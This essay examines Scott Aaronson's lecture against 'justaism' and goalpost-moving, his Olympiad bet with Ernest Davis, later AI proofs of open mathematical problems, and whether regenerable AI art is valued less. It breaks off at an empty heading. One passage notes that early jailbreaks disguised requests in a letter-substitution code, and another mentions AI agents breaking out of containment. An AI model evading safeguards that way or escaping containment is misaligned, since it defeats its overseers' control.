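# Scott Aaronson on "justaism" and human specialness in the age of AI

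## The lecture and its case against "justaism"

Scott Aaronson is a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin. He mainly studies quantum computing, or what computers that exploit quantum physics could and couldn't do. He has kept a widely read blog since 2005. He told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he has known the people who worry that AI threatens human survival since the early days of their movement.

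On 12 February 2024 he posted *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* on that blog, a written version of a talk he had given a couple of weeks earlier at MindFest, a meeting in Florida on minds and machines. By then he had worked part-time for a year and a half at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on what theoretical computer science could do for AI safety. His main project there was a watermark for AI text. It steers a model's random choices of words into a pattern that ordinary readers don't notice but anyone with a secret key can detect. OpenAI hadn't yet put it to use.

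Much work on AI safety is about how to stop AI from going disastrously wrong. In his lecture, Aaronson instead asks "What are we still for?" if AI goes right and keeps improving until it does just about any mental task at least as well as people do.

Aaronson starts the lecture with the speed of recent progress in AI and the futures it might lead to. He then attacks justaism, the habit of dismissing AI as "just a" something, and the related habit of moving the goalposts, where people replace a test of machine ability with a harder one once a machine passes it. He predicts that AI will match the best humans at any contest with objective rules, and asks what would be left for humans after that. He suggests that people may care less for work that a machine can regenerate at the click of a button, and that physics may rule out an exact copy of a human being. In the last section, he proposes teaching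 AIs to value beings that nobody can copy. The attack on justaism has to come early because someone who feels sure that AI will never amount to much has no reason to ask what humans would still be for.

### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers cut an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words). They feed the network a stretch of text, and it outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to give the true next token a higher probability. After trillions of tokens, the predictions become very good.

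The bare model does nothing by itself. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) describes it as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over the next token. To get a chatbot, engineers wrap this function in two loops. The inner loop draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in until the reply is complete. The outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the system's replies.

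Predicting text is only the first stage of ChatGPT's training. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, tried out the raw version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model small enough to run on a laptop. Given a fragment about who was president in 1880, a model like that tends to continue with invented textbook prose, because more prose usually follows such words in its training text. Developers therefore tune the model on examples of following instructions, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the training procedure pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. "Next-token predictor" accurately describes the first stage of training and the form of the output at every stage, but it describes little of the later training, which rewards whole answers.

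### Two questions and the slide between them

Aaronson begins by separating two questions. The empirical question is whether AI will match and surpass humans at all tasks, take over civilization, or threaten human existence. The philosophical question is whether AI will ever truly think or only appear to. He holds that these are logically distinct, so a person can answer yes to either one and no to the other. For example, a machine could design drugs, win lawsuits and command armies with no inner life, while a robot could have the real but modest mind of a mouse and threaten nobody's job.

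Justaism is his name for a major way in which people run the two together. He introduces the word as something "we could call" the habit, which suggests a fresh coinage without proving one. (By November 2025 the hosts of the podcast episode Increments' *Is AI Just a Tool?* (2025) were joking with him about "the church of just-ism".) The believer says that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor, or justa function approximator, a gigantic autocomplete, a stochastic parrot. And from this it "follows" that AI taking over from humanity is a science-fiction fantasy, or perhaps a cynical distraction from the harm AI does now. The scare quotes are Aaronson's. He doesn't spell out the gap they point to, but it shows up once the inference is on paper:

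1. GPT is just a next-token predictor.
2. A next-token predictor doesn't truly think. It only seems to.
3. Therefore AI will not take over from humanity, or matter all that much.

The conclusion is about what AI will do, while everything above it is about what GPT is, so the argument needs a further "ceiling premise", roughly that there is a limit to what a machine that works this way can do. Such premises are sometimes true. A thermostat really is just a strip of metal that bends in the heat, but we know independently how little a bending strip can do. *Against LLM reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that comparisons with look-up tables and autocomplete "smuggle in corollaries" of this sort, such as that models merely memorise or that they fail on anything unlike their training data. Those claims need to be tested, and calling a model "just" autocomplete doesn't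 test them.

Aaronson replies with a joke. A commenter on his blog had argued that GPT doesn't interpret sentences or learn, but only seems-to-interpret and seems-to-learn. Great, Aaronson answered, and it won't change civilization, "it'll only seem-to-change it!" His point is that a system's effects are real even if it only seems to think. If a system names the right disease as often as a good doctor does, patients still get the right treatment, even if it only seems to diagnose them.

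This works as long as the appearance holds up. A system that only seems to understand contracts might do fine until it meets an unusual clause, and then cost somebody money. So the joke shows that the ceiling premise is missing, but not that it is false. Seth Finkelstein, a commenter under the lecture, found a second problem. He called the line a "nice zinger" that blurs the difference between AI having an economic and cultural impact and AI turning us all into paperclips (the stock example of a catastrophe in which a machine uses up the world for some trivial goal). One can expect a lot of the former and none of the latter. Finkelstein has a point, because the justaist in the lecture denies that AI will take over, while Aaronson's retort is about whether it will change civilization, which is much easier to defend.

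### Could it all be a lookup table?

A crude version of the ceiling premise is that a language model stores answers humans wrote and repeats them. If that were true, the model could never go beyond what people had already written.

Aaronson describes a dream about this idea in a later blog post, *I Had A Dream*. A fellow computer science professor shakes him by the shoulders and tells him that loading known answers into a table and searching it isn't AI, and that a bigger table is only a bigger piece of garbage. He starts to say that there is "an exponential blowup in the number of possible questions", but she interrupts him.

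Aaronson didn't get to the arithmetic, but with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are (10⁴)⁵⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ possible 50-word strings, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each position, there would still be 10⁵⁰ questions. A table with 10¹⁴ entries, one for every token in a training set of a hundred trillion tokens, would cover one in 10³⁶ of them. Stored answers therefore can't explain why someone who types in a long, new question gets a relevant answer.

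The professor replies that training a neural net just slices up the table and statistically recombines it to disguise what is going on. Counting questions doesn't refute this. It shows that the model computes its answers instead of retrieving them, but not how well it computes them. One commenter, John Schilling, agreed with her, arguing that a recombination of the internet can never be smarter than the internet, so the result is fast, cheap mediocrity.

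Another commenter, Nadbor, replied with an example. Suppose someone writes that they multiplied two large random primes, gives the product, and then names the two primes. Writing this is easy because the writer started with the primes, but predicting the ending requires factoring the product, which is far harder. Predicting a text perfectly can therefore take more skill than writing it. The example shows that the goal of predicting human text does not by itself limit a machine to the level of the humans who wrote it, though it does not show that training on the internet teaches a model to factor huge numbers.

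### What the parrot paper says

"Stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper is mostly about harm. Bender (2025), a set of lecture slides, lists its concerns as the environmental impact and financial cost of ever larger models, poorly documented training data full of prejudice, and fluent text that misleads people. The phrase is part of the paper's argument about meaning. According to the paper, a language model strings word forms together by probability, and readers supply the meaning they find in the text. The paper argues that the model has no intent to communicate and no model of the world or the reader's state of mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

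The paper also says that language models succeed only at tasks where manipulating linguistic form is enough. This is a claim about the limits of what models can do, published by serious people, and it deserves more attention than the slogan. Its weakness is that it's hard to know in advance which tasks those are. If a model writes a program that runs, a defender can say that programming was a matter of form all along. The claim then survives, but it can no longer be used to predict what models won't be able to do.

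Salvaggio (2026) goes through the passage on meaning line by line as a sympathetic reader. Salvaggio answers the obvious objection, that training data is full of people sharing thoughts with listeners, by arguing that the data carries only the surface of that activity: "a dog can go to church, but it cannot be Catholic." On this reading, looking up a live train timetable doesn't help either, because the train's position reaches the model as more text. But Salvaggio finds it hardest to accept the claim that these systems have no model of the reader's mind, because a whole industry tunes them toward an imagined reader.

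Bender's position has not softened since. One theme of *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview with Bender, is that careless human-like descriptions of software hide harms and let people avoid responsibility for them. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and denies that "AI" names any coherent set of technologies. Programs that fold proteins, play chess, translate and produce text are separate and purpose-built, Bender argues, and grouping them together creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. This is a better argument against a coming takeover than the parrot comparison, because it denies that there is a single technology whose progress can be extrapolated. It is plainly right about chess engines and protein folding but fits language models much less well, since the same network now translates, writes code and answers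 questions about history.

Some of what they say comes close to Aaronson's caricature. Bender says in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) that today's tools share little with the thinking, feeling machines of science fiction, and she is more concerned about the immediate risks. In Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru says that "magical machine gods don't exist", and that when journalists ask how she knows, she tells them she is not the person they should be asking. She sees talk of extinction as a story that the billionaires who fund AI tell to suggest that they should be the ones controlling it. This argument addresses the billionaires' motives rather than how the models work, and they could still be right about what AI does even though they have something to sell.

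Other critics don't make the slide. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, object both to people who use the parrot as a put-down and to people who soften their criticism each time the models improve. Their concern is in what sense the models work and who bears the burden, so their complaint would stand even if a model got better at everything.

Finkelstein's main objection was that Aaronson was knocking down "weakmen", bad arguments that real people make but not the best ones available. He suggested a stronger version, that GPT "doesn't have an internal worldview". He granted that people somewhere may reason from "AIs don't really think" to "no big economic impact", but thought they weren't worth much of an hour's talk. Aaronson answered that the supposed weakmen are "currently dominant across large swaths" of linguistics, cognitive science and AI ethics. He conceded that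 "the deeper questions are deeper", but said nobody can get to subtler questions about what a model knows or wants until someone deals with the weakmen.

Aaronson named no one, and the evidence on who was right is mixed. He didn't invent the view. In another post he thanks his YouTube critics, many of whom told him he had failed to grasp that an AI is "just a program", for reassuring him that he wasn't arguing with strawmen. Academic justaists are harder to identify. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) quoted Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London as a representative of the "just next token" view. Shanahan then wrote that he had never held it and regretted his wording. His point was that the word "belief" naturally applies to creatures that can, for example, walk over to a pot and check whether there is water in it. A simple chatbot can't do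 that, so he urges caution with the word, but less caution as engineers add vision, tools and bodies.

### Does "just" rule anything out?

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also point out that the parrot and the next-token predictor, both on Aaronson's list, are different criticisms. A parrot mimics sounds without predicting anything, while a predictor might in principle be sensitive to meaning. They mainly ask where the reduction should stop. Only arithmetic underlies the tokens, but they don't call the model just a number cruncher, because training gave the arithmetic a goal that concerns tokens. But later training gave the system further goals, such as answering questions well. They liken chatbots to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to redesign it for children. They contrast this with WD-40, which people use as a lubricant although its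 makers only ever developed it to displace water.

These philosophers accept the inference that Aaronson attacks. They write that if models were just next-token predictors, it would be hard to see how such models could pose an existential threat. Their argument therefore depends on showing that the label is wrong. Aaronson's position is stronger here, because tokens can be computer code or instructions to a bank, and their effects don't depend on the best philosophical description of what produced them.

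*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, sets two conditions for explaining a mental ability away. The mechanical explanation has to compete with the mental one, so that accepting the first means giving up the second, and it has to be the better of the two. Such explanations compete less often than they seem to. Neurons explain what people do, but we don't usually conclude that people have no beliefs. Similarly, when a model has to fill in the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", predicting the next token is a small exercise in logic.

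"It predicts tokens" is the weaker explanation because it fits any output, right or wrong, so we can't use it to predict where a model will fail. This undermines the ceiling premise in particular, because a description that fits every level of performance can't set an upper limit on performance.

Scott Alexander makes a related argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, but people doing arithmetic aren't thinking about reproduction. At a lower level of explanation, according to the neuroscientific theory of predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input, much as a model learns by predicting tokens. Alexander says humans are mere predictors on the same levels that AIs are. In her slides, Bender considers a similar question, how people know they aren't stochastic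 parrots themselves, and responds with definitions of dehumanization. Her answer is a moral one, though Alexander intends his argument as a point about explanation.

Alexander admits that the likeness is inexact, and a comment by Joshua Zelinsky under *I Had A Dream* points out one apparent difference. Some early tricks for getting around a model's safeguards put the request in a simple letter-substitution code. No human would drop a moral objection because the request came in code. Something in those models differed from human goals and judgment, though such a difference needn't make a machine less capable.

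The last and best objection is that models lack an internal worldview. The usual evidence is that they make strange mistakes. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash and the surgeon says "that boy is my son"; the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have kept giving this answer even when the riddle made it clear that the surgeon was a man. But people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many say two, although the Ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues observe that such errors reveal a shortcut but don't establish that there is no worldview behind it.

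Better evidence comes from looking inside the models. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* recounts how the OpenAI researcher Alec Radford trained a model to predict the next character in a pile of reviews, and found that it had come to track whether a review was happy or angry. It hadn't been asked to do this, but tracking the mood made the next character easier to predict. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how Anthropic researchers tested whether the model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead. They gave it a line of verse ending in "grab it" and had it write a second line to rhyme. If the model picked each word without regard to later ones, signs of a rhyme should appear only near the end of the line. Instead, the researchers found activity that represented "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. When they suppressed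 that activity, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit", and when they put in "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

The model had planned its rhyme, if only in a thin sense, and the plan shaped the words leading up to it. That is far from having a worldview, but it shows that when this model predicts the next token, its internal computation isn't limited to that token.

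None of this settles whether a model is conscious, and on that question the debunkers still have a good argument. Grzankowski and colleagues grant that when a model reports pain or joy, its training on countless human descriptions of those feelings plausibly explains the report completely, without any real feeling. The same argument doesn't work against a program that runs or a diagnosis that turns out to be correct, because those results can be checked without trusting the model.

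## What would count as real ability, and the moving of goalposts

If we can't infer what a machine is unable to do from the label "next-token predictor", we need another way to judge its ability. In the lecture, Aaronson offers two tests of performance rather than a list of criteria. One is the Turing test, which he treats as a challenge to say in advance what would convince you. The other, which he calls the Aaronson Thesis, is a prediction about contests with objective rules.

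### The Turing test as a challenge

In Alan Turing's Imitation Game, a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Aaronson sees it as an early attempt to head off justaism and goalpost-moving. We already regard other people as conscious after nothing more than a conversation, so Aaronson has Turing ask what kind of conversation it takes, and whether it needs humor, poetry, morality or scientific brilliance. If a machine can hold a conversation you can't tell apart from that one, and you still refuse to call it conscious, you need a better reason than that it isn't made of meat.

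The Imitation Game works well against people who choose their standard only after seeing the result. Passing it doesn't prove that a machine is conscious, because a skeptic can reply that conversation is good evidence of a mind only in creatures built like us. It is also an awkward measure of ability, since a superb machine chemist might fail by answering too fast. Aaronson concedes that the game generally isn't what we want in practice. Customers and governments may insist on knowing whether they are dealing with a person or a machine, and his watermark was meant to help them find out.

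### The Aaronson Thesis, clause by clause

The Thesis covers any game or contest that has suitably objective rules, wasn't specifically designed to tell humans from machines, and offers an AI suitably many examples of play. Aaronson says it is "only a matter of years" before AI "on the current paradigm" matches or beats the best human performance in any such contest. He admits that the Thesis includes several "weasel phrases" but still calls it falsifiable.

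Because the Thesis requires objective rules, it covers chess and mathematics exams, where everyone can agree on the score, but excludes most of art and friendship. It therefore doesn't say that AI will match everything humans do, and Aaronson stresses that objective contests "might not exhaust what we care about". The requirement also excludes a task that matters a great deal to the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Penrose thinks that human mathematicians can nevertheless just see that the axioms of set theory are consistent, and that no computer can. Aaronson doesn't know how to score this, any more than he could score "actually taste the taste of a fresh strawberry", because a machine can always claim to have done it. Penrose's view can be tested only indirectly. If human insight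 really goes beyond computation, machines should at some point get stuck on theorems that people can prove.

The clause about contests built to tell humans from machines excludes the Turing test. This is reasonable, because the designer of such a contest can keep changing it to target whatever machines still do badly.

"A matter of years" is a much weaker claim than it sounds. Without a date, it isn't a real prediction, because if a machine fails this year, a defender can always ask for a few more years.

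In the comments under the lecture, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and a friend of Aaronson's, asked him whether AlphaGeometry counted as part of "the current paradigm". A student in Davis's department had just built the system with a team from Google DeepMind. It solved geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high school students. It combined a language model, trained on an immense collection of synthetic geometry proofs, with a hand-coded theorem prover, and people had to translate each problem into symbols. Aaronson answered "Yes, absolutely", and said that all the other high-profile successes of deep learning in the past decade counted too, including hybrids.

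That answer makes the clause too easy to satisfy. If a neural network anywhere in the system is enough, almost anything a leading lab would build in the 2020s would probably qualify. The interesting version of the Thesis is about general-purpose language models that read a problem in plain English and solve it without a hand-built prover. That version could easily have turned out false.

Another commenter, Michael Brunnbauer, asked about domains where an AI can't have enough examples of play. A program can play Go against itself millions of times, but to practice war it needs a simulation of war, and every assumption in the simulation is a weakness that a real enemy might exploit. In the arts and sciences, humans judge what is new and interesting, and their slowness limits how fast an AI can practice. The need for enough examples limits what the Thesis covers. It also lets the Thesis's defenders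 excuse any failure by saying that the AI hadn't seen enough examples, unless they said beforehand how many would be enough.

### The AI effect

People were moving the goalposts for AI long before language models, a pattern commonly called the AI effect. In her history *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox": once AI researchers solve a problem, people stop treating the solution as evidence of intelligence, which leaves the field with only its unsolved problems. Douglas Hofstadter popularized a shorter version from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks observed that once people understand how a system works, they tend to call it just computation. Speech recognition, for example, was once a core problem in AI and is now a standard phone feature.

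The AI effect differs from justaism in that it follows a success. After a machine wins at chess, for example, people decide that chess never took much intelligence. Justaism appeals to the mechanism, so someone can dismiss a model as a next-token predictor before it has done anything. Brooks's remark shows how the two can combine, when people explain a success and then use the explanation to belittle it.

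Aaronson describes the history as a series of retreats by skeptics. People considered chess the pinnacle of human strategy until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then everyone claimed to have always known it would happen. Skeptics then called Go an infinitely richer game, until DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. After that, they said they would take notice when AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

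Davis replied, "You're rewriting history." Progress in chess had been gradual, he said, so Deep Blue's win wasn't hugely surprising, but nobody was unimpressed. Everyone he knew outside IBM was astonished when its Watson system won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and everyone was surprised by AlphaGo. Nobody is blasé about these results now either, he said, but people disagree about what they imply for the future. Aaronson answered that he had lived through the same milestones and had "vivid memories" of doctrinaire skeptics who trivialized each one as soon as AI reached it. But he conceded that not everyone had done this, and that other skeptics may have been both less surprised and more impressed.

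Both men were relying on memory, and both could be right. A crowd can seem to move its goalposts even if no one in it does, because different people speak up after each result. Davis's question about the future is also fair, because you can be amazed by AlphaGo and still doubt that you can learn much about medicine from it. The best way to catch someone moving a goalpost is to have them write down where it is, as Aaronson and Davis had done.

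### The Olympiad bet

Aaronson had bet Davis $100 that AI would win gold at the IMO by 2026. At the time of the lecture, AlphaGeometry could do only geometry, which Davis noted was enough for a bronze medal at best. That summer, two DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42, enough for silver. Davis responded in verse in *AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad*. He pointed out that the systems couldn't start until people had translated the problems for them, and judged them "not a patch on human beings at the present date". He wouldn't guess how long this would last: "Forever? For a century? A decade? Maybe less?"

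A year later, in July 2025, a version of DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems for 35 points, exactly the cutoff for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it no longer needed the problems translated. It worked from the official statements in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit of four and a half hours, whereas the 2024 systems had taken two to three days. The IMO's own coordinators graded its answers. OpenAI announced the same score for its own language model, but it had hired its own judges.

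On the terms in the lecture, Aaronson won the bet before the deadline, though neither man seems to have announced that it was settled. Davis wrote about the result within days but did not mention the wager. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, he and Marcus (2025) called the scores "awfully impressive" but pointed out that 26 students had done better, five of them with perfect papers. Both systems scored zero on the sixth problem. The result was therefore enough to win the bet but not yet to establish the Thesis that AI will match the best humans. It did at least answer the worry about hybrids, since both systems were language models writing proofs in prose.

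Some commentators doubted that the medal showed much about AI's ability to do research. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was far beyond any system. Willison (2025) quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt, who noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt thought that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that there would be AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year, but Davis and Marcus dismissed this as "pure fantasy."

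### From contests to open problems

Anyone attempting an Olympiad problem knows that somebody has already solved it, and can learn from decades of past papers. With an open problem, there are no earlier solutions to copy, and nobody knows whether the statement is true or which branch of mathematics has the tools to settle it. Since no human has solved the problem, a machine that does has done better than everyone who tried.

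Aaronson saw a small example in September 2025. He and the quantum computing researcher Freek Witteveen needed to show that the largest eigenvalue of a certain matrix E (one of the numbers describing how the matrix stretches space) couldn't stay extremely close to 1 as they varied a parameter. Aaronson (2025) recounts in *The QMA Singularity* that GPT-5 first gave him a confident wrong answer. He explained the mistake, and after a few more rounds it suggested adding up 1/(1 − λ) over all the eigenvalues λ of E. This sum becomes enormous when any eigenvalue gets close to 1, and it is a simple enough function of the parameter to analyze with existing tools. Readers pointed out that similar tricks were well known, and one proposed a better function. Aaronson agreed that the idea should have been obvious but said he would have called it clever if a student had suggested it. He thought AI almost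 certainly couldn't yet write a whole paper.

Eight months later an unreleased OpenAI model settled a famous problem by itself. The problem is how many pairs among n dots on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that the number can never grow much faster than n, and more exactly that it is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. According to Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, his former student Lijie Chen simply gave the model the problem, and it returned an argument of several pages. The model constructed sets of dots with about n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is near 10⁻³⁸. The conjecture is false because ε stays fixed as n grows. A human, Will Sawin, soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) singles the problem out among Erdős's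 thousands as both simple to explain and mathematically deep.

Aaronson himself listed the reasons for caution. We hear less about the hundreds of problems the model failed to solve. Humans had mostly tried to prove Erdős right, and the counterexample needed algebraic number theory, which few experts on the problem know. He wrote that perhaps AI was, at least for now, "merely" picking fruit that people had missed by accident.

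Bigger results followed. In September an OpenAI model solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The problem is whether smooth solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time. The model proved that they can if a smooth external force acts on the fluid. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) puts the computing cost at $15 million or more and the length of the solution at 166 pages. He credits both humans and AI with crucial contributions, since the work built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Two months later the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result.

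On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results. Among them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked toward it for as long as he had known her. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof and some of the others came with certificates in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but that humans had understood almost none of them. Moshkovitz called the proof's central construction "some alien craziness" and found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI to read it.

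According to the Riemann hypothesis, the number of primes up to n stays very close to what you would expect if each number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, with an error of roughly √n at most. The hypothesis was still open in 2024, when Aaronson joked under an AI-made picture in his lecture that ChatGPT had helped him with the image, then added that it was only kidding. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved a more general form of the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in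 the argument.

The people who said that an Olympiad medal didn't show research ability were right, but research ability followed much sooner than most of them expected. The record strongly supports the Thesis on objective contests. It even suggests that the clause about examples of play was more cautious than necessary, since nobody could show a model earlier proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. But mathematics is an unusually favorable case, because a proof is right or wrong and a program can check it, so a model can practice with instant feedback. A commenter named Chris objected under Aaronson's post on the unit distance problem that most work isn't like this. He suggested that the main difficulty in programming is figuring out what you want the program to do. Brunnbauer's examples of war and art are as open as they were in 2024.

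### The shell game, and when a new goalpost is fair

By September, Aaronson had lost patience with what he called a "neverending shell game", in which people say that of course AI can do the latest dramatic thing, ask to be woken when it does the next one, and then name another. He recalled that twenty years earlier, even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed that they should be alarmed by AI agents breaking out of containment and by AI solving major math problems, up to the Clay Institute's. He proposes sending the news back to 2006 and asking whether people then would have seen the start of a runaway acceleration in AI. He thinks the honest answer is yes, and adds, "No backsies." By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved another famous conjecture, and Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he was done arguing with "the flat-earthers"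 who deny such proofs.

This is Turing's challenge again, and it works against anyone who did name those events in advance. It's less fair to someone who never thought that a solved problem would prove much. Many of the comments on the unit distance result expressed that view. One commenter said that mathematics is centuries of accumulated theory, which the AI had relied on, and "not just a collection of isolated puzzles". Another asked whether a machine that beats Erdős and Euler at solving problems can replace David Hilbert or Alexander Grothendieck, who built theories. Aaronson answered that the trend mattered more than any one result, and asked what exactly the doubters thought the ceiling would be, and why.

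There is a good case for some reassessment. In 2024 Stam Nicolis, commenting on the lecture, suggested that if a program can solve Olympiad problems, the problems "might actually miss something important" that the people who set them hadn't noticed. We often choose a test because, in humans, passing it goes along with something else we value. If a machine passes without having that other quality, the test was a poor measure, and it would be silly to keep using it. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues along these lines that theorems and proofs were always the residue of mathematics, and that its product is human understanding. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI made a similar point in The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), saying that the models are weak at understanding why they are doing what they are doing, and that they "don't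 have broader agendas". His colleague Noam Brown, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, said that OpenAI's model wasn't building new branches of mathematics.

Mathematicians would hold an opaque proof by a human to this standard too, so they didn't invent it to keep machines out. When a computer helped prove the four-color theorem in 1976, many complained that the proof explained nothing. Even Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that mathematicians won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean until they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he expects to take years.

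But understanding and theory-building are different kinds of goalpost. If the product of mathematics is *human* understanding, no machine can have it on its own, however capable. Collas's argument is therefore about the purpose of mathematics and doesn't limit what AI can do. Theory-building could be a real test of ability, since a machine might invent a concept that mathematicians then organize a whole field around. But mathematicians would need years to decide whether the concept was any good, and they would have no objective rules for deciding, so the Thesis includes no prediction about theory-building. Anyone who proposes it as the next goalpost should be ready to say what would count as success.

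Aaronson wrote in September that he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. If he does prove one, he says, it will be for enjoyment or edification, his own or other people's.

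## Why work that can be regenerated may be valued less

The Aaronson Thesis does not cover songs or stories. Aaronson discusses them using the example of his daughter Lily, who was 11 at the time of the lecture and enjoyed writing fantasy stories. GPT can also write stories, perhaps technically "better" ones, and he wonders whether hers will ever surpass GPT's best. This leads him to ask what it means to call one story better than another.

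### From the Beatles to the refresh button

Aaronson divides the Beatles' merit into broad ideas about where 1960s music should go and skill in carrying those ideas out. If an AI given their back catalogue wrote 5,000 new songs in the manner of "Yesterday" and "Hey Jude", he thinks most people would say it had matched only the skill. They would want to know whether it would have decided to write "A Day in the Life" when nobody had written anything like it. He quotes Schopenhauer's version of this distinction, in which talent hits a target others can't hit and genius hits one others can't see.

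Aaronson suggests that by 1967 the Beatles were aiming at something no musician had quite aimed at before, and that we remember them because they got a whole civilization to want it too. We now judge songs by a standard they helped to set, just as we judge plays by one that Shakespeare helped to set. If so, greatness depends partly on whether an audience follows. An AI could write something just as new and still not be recognized as a genius, because people chose not to go along with it.

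Aaronson suggests that people might decline to follow an AI in one artistic direction because it never really "commits" to anything, and they can see a thousand other directions it could have taken. When he used AI to make poems and pictures, he never wanted to frame one, however good it was, because he knew he could refresh the browser window and get a thousand others on the same topic that were, on average, equally good. Sharing them also seemed pointless, since his friends could make their own.

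One possible reason is that a person picked one work out of the thousand. But then, Aaronson says, the person made the "executive decision", with some technical help from the AI. We already treat photographers this way. They may take hundreds of pictures and show one, and we credit them rather than the camera.

In Aaronson's view, a human choice matters because life is short and can't be rewound. A writer can say "this is my book", or even "these are my 100 books", but can't write every book that anyone might ask for.

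Aaronson admits that he is being "completely unfair to AIs here". The AI's poem would be exactly as good if we all agreed not to look at the other 10,000. But he is forecasting how people's intuitions will develop, and unfair intuitions can still be common. He predicts that people will care less about AI's work, which psychologists can check, but his argument doesn't show that the work is worse.

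### Copying and redrawing

Aaronson's description of AI as "rewindable and repeatable and reproducible" combines copying, which produces the same work again, with redrawing, which produces a different work that is about as good. A language model's settings determine which one a user gets. If the software always takes the most probable next token, the same prompt gives the same poem every time, apart from small numerical differences between machines, whereas drawing tokens at random gives a new poem with each click.

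Aaronson didn't buy a frame for the poem because he could hit refresh and get a different one. With the randomness turned off, refreshing would only return the same poem, and he would have to change the prompt to get another. Copying can't be what makes the poem less valuable, since millions of people own the same recording of "A Day in the Life" and nobody thinks less of the song for it. But copying does matter indirectly. The model's weights are stored, so an operator can start a second attempt from exactly the same state as the first. A novelist can't do this, because she has already written the first book when she tries again.

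A work can be valued even when many others are just as good. Monet painted water lilies about 250 times, and museums are still glad to have one. Each painting took some of his limited time, so nobody could get another just by asking. The AI's poem seems to be valued less because another can be generated with almost no effort.

Suppose engineers let a model write a single poem and then delete every copy of its weights. Nobody can click refresh to get another, so by Aaronson's reasoning the poem should be worth framing. Many people would probably call it a stunt, because the engineers imposed the scarcity and, as far as anyone can tell, the model gave nothing up. If that reaction is right, commitment requires that the maker have something to lose, as well as irreversibility. Aaronson's remarks about human frailty and mortality suggest this further requirement, but his point about refreshing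 doesn't establish it on its own.

### What the experiments have found

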